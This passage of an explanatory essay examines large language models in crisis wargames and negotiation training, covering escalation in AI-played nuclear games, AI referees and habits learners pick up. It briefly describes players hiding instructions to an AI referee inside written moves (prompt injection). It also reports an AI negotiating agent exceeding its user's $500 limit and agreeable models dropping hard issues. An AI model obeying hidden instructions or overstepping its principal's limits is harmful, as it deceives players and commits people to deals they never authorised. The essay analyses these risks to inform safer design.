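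### Was it the goal, the menu or the model?

A 2026 test described in War on the Rocks had a very different result. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute, and AI players could make any move. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second version, the organisers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, the organisers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

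The organisers suspect that escalation comes from a game's objectives and not from the models themselves. They were responding to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who had blamed the models' training text, which contains a lot about deterrence and coercion and relatively little about backing down. The organisers admit that their test can't settle the matter. It differed from Payne's in at least two ways: the players had no set goals at first and no menu of moves. The organisers also ran each version only a few times.

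The first version almost certainly differs from Payne's games in some important way. If its true rate of nuclear use had been 95 per cent, as in his games, the chance of three peaceful runs in a row would have been about 1 in 8,000. But a few peaceful runs can't show that a model is safe, because even with a true rate of 30 per cent, three in a row would happen about a third of the time. Payne's sample is also small. It covered only three models and seven scenarios, and even if the games were independent, nuclear use in 20 out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 76 per cent.

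*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) offers better evidence that goals matter. Hogan and Brennen used their software, Snow Globe, which lets AI players describe their moves in their own words, to run a crisis between two invented countries 20 times with each of three combinations of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in one game with two "doves", four with a dove and a "hawk", and 14 with two hawks. The players didn't choose from a menu of moves, so a menu can't explain the difference. However, doves were instructed to avoid war no matter what, and hawks to pursue their aims even if that meant starting a war, so the experiment mainly shows that the models followed their instructions.

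To separate the explanations, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, with several models, in four versions: with and without an order to win, and each of those with and without a menu. Human players would have to play all four versions as well, since a menu or an order to win might make them more aggressive too. Researchers would also need to repeat the test as models change, since newer models have already replaced the three Payne used, as he expected.

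Organisers who use an AI opponent now should assume that one sentence in its instructions can decide whether the crisis ends in a settlement or a nuclear strike. They should write that sentence as carefully as a human player's role sheet and show it to the players in the debrief.

### The model as referee

Refereeing may be easier to hand over to AI models, because many crisis games already depend on one person's judgement. Snow Globe's referee receives every player's plan and combines them into a story of what happens next. Hogan and Brennen found that adding the words "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to make it produce riots, attacks and other events that no leader had ordered. In RAND's Cold War Game, a group called "Nature" had the job of introducing such events.

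The referee sometimes repeated itself from one turn to the next, or invented plans that players had never made. Hogan and Brennen consider invention necessary, because a referee has to make things up to say what happens next. But invented plans could ruin a game about treaties. If the referee falsely reports that a government has secretly broken an agreement, the other players will learn to distrust a player who meant to keep it. Each player should therefore be able to correct the account of their own move before the others see it.

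Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* is a player's account of a game refereed by AI. He played the United States in The Great Panic, a game about a zombie outbreak in 2030, and finished second. Each turn, he wrote two public actions and received the results as a briefing and a page of news headlines. He offered American states $3 trillion if they accepted federal authority, then read in the headlines that the plan was in trouble. He proposed a joint task force to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and later to the African Union, and both agreed.

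The AI referee did not approve every plan, and a European plan for unity misfired. People did the bargaining. The American and Russian players argued for two turns about a shared laboratory in Alaska, because Russia wanted its scientists to travel freely and the United States wanted the final say. This arrangement is sensible for training because the players practise negotiating with one another while the AI referees.

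The author had played The Great Panic before with human referees, but the players and their moves were different, so his account can't show which referee was better. AI models have been compared with people at labelling the tactics in negotiation transcripts, which is much easier than deciding whether a blockade would work. Ray Friedman of Vanderbilt University reported at a Program on Negotiation conference on AI that the models' labels matched those of human coders 73 to 75 per cent of the time. A fair test of refereeing would have a model and several experienced human referees rule separately on the same moves. The organisers could then check whether the model disagreed with the human referees more than they disagreed with one another.

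A player could also hide an instruction to an AI referee in the text of a written move. This trick extracted secrets in the MIT competition and might work on a referee too. A facilitator should therefore read the moves and be able to overrule the model.

An AI referee could also make games short enough for senior officials. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* lists The Great Awakening, an AI-refereed teaching game that takes 45 to 60 minutes, far less time than Intelligence Rising.

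### Learning the machine's habits

People who practise with an AI system may get better at dealing with that system but not with people. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), the evidence is mixed on whether the two kinds of negotiation are alike. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several leading models played the same trading games. People and models achieved similar total gains within their own groups, but the models traded more conservatively. A learner could therefore score normally against a model while picking up habits that suit an unusually cautious partner.

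Some habits of AI models would teach learners bad lessons. Shea and colleagues found that models tend to be agreeable, and that if a user refused to discuss the price, their bot stopped discussing it too. A learner could conclude that avoiding a hard issue does no harm. AI negotiators also exceed their users' limits. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of an agent that agreed to pay $900 for a phone when its user wanted to spend $500. If an AI counterpart in a mock treaty negotiation gave way like that, the learner would get credit for a concession that no real delegation would have the authority to make.

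If a whole ministry trains with the same model, everyone may pick up the same bad habit. Human partners have different faults, so a learner who practices with several is less likely to mistake one person's quirks for a rule. Running more sessions with one model won't reveal the problem. War on the Rocks compares this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

Payne's games, in which all the players were AI models, show how this kind of learning can lead to defeat. In one, Claude was well ahead with two turns left. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, and Claude took this as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated by threatening a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude had described its opponent's past behaviour accurately, but the deadline had changed that behaviour. An official who has rehearsed twenty times with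 one patient, predictable model could make the same mistake with a real government. Changing the model and its instructions between sessions would help, and the last rehearsal before real talks should be with a person who is free to take offence and walk out.
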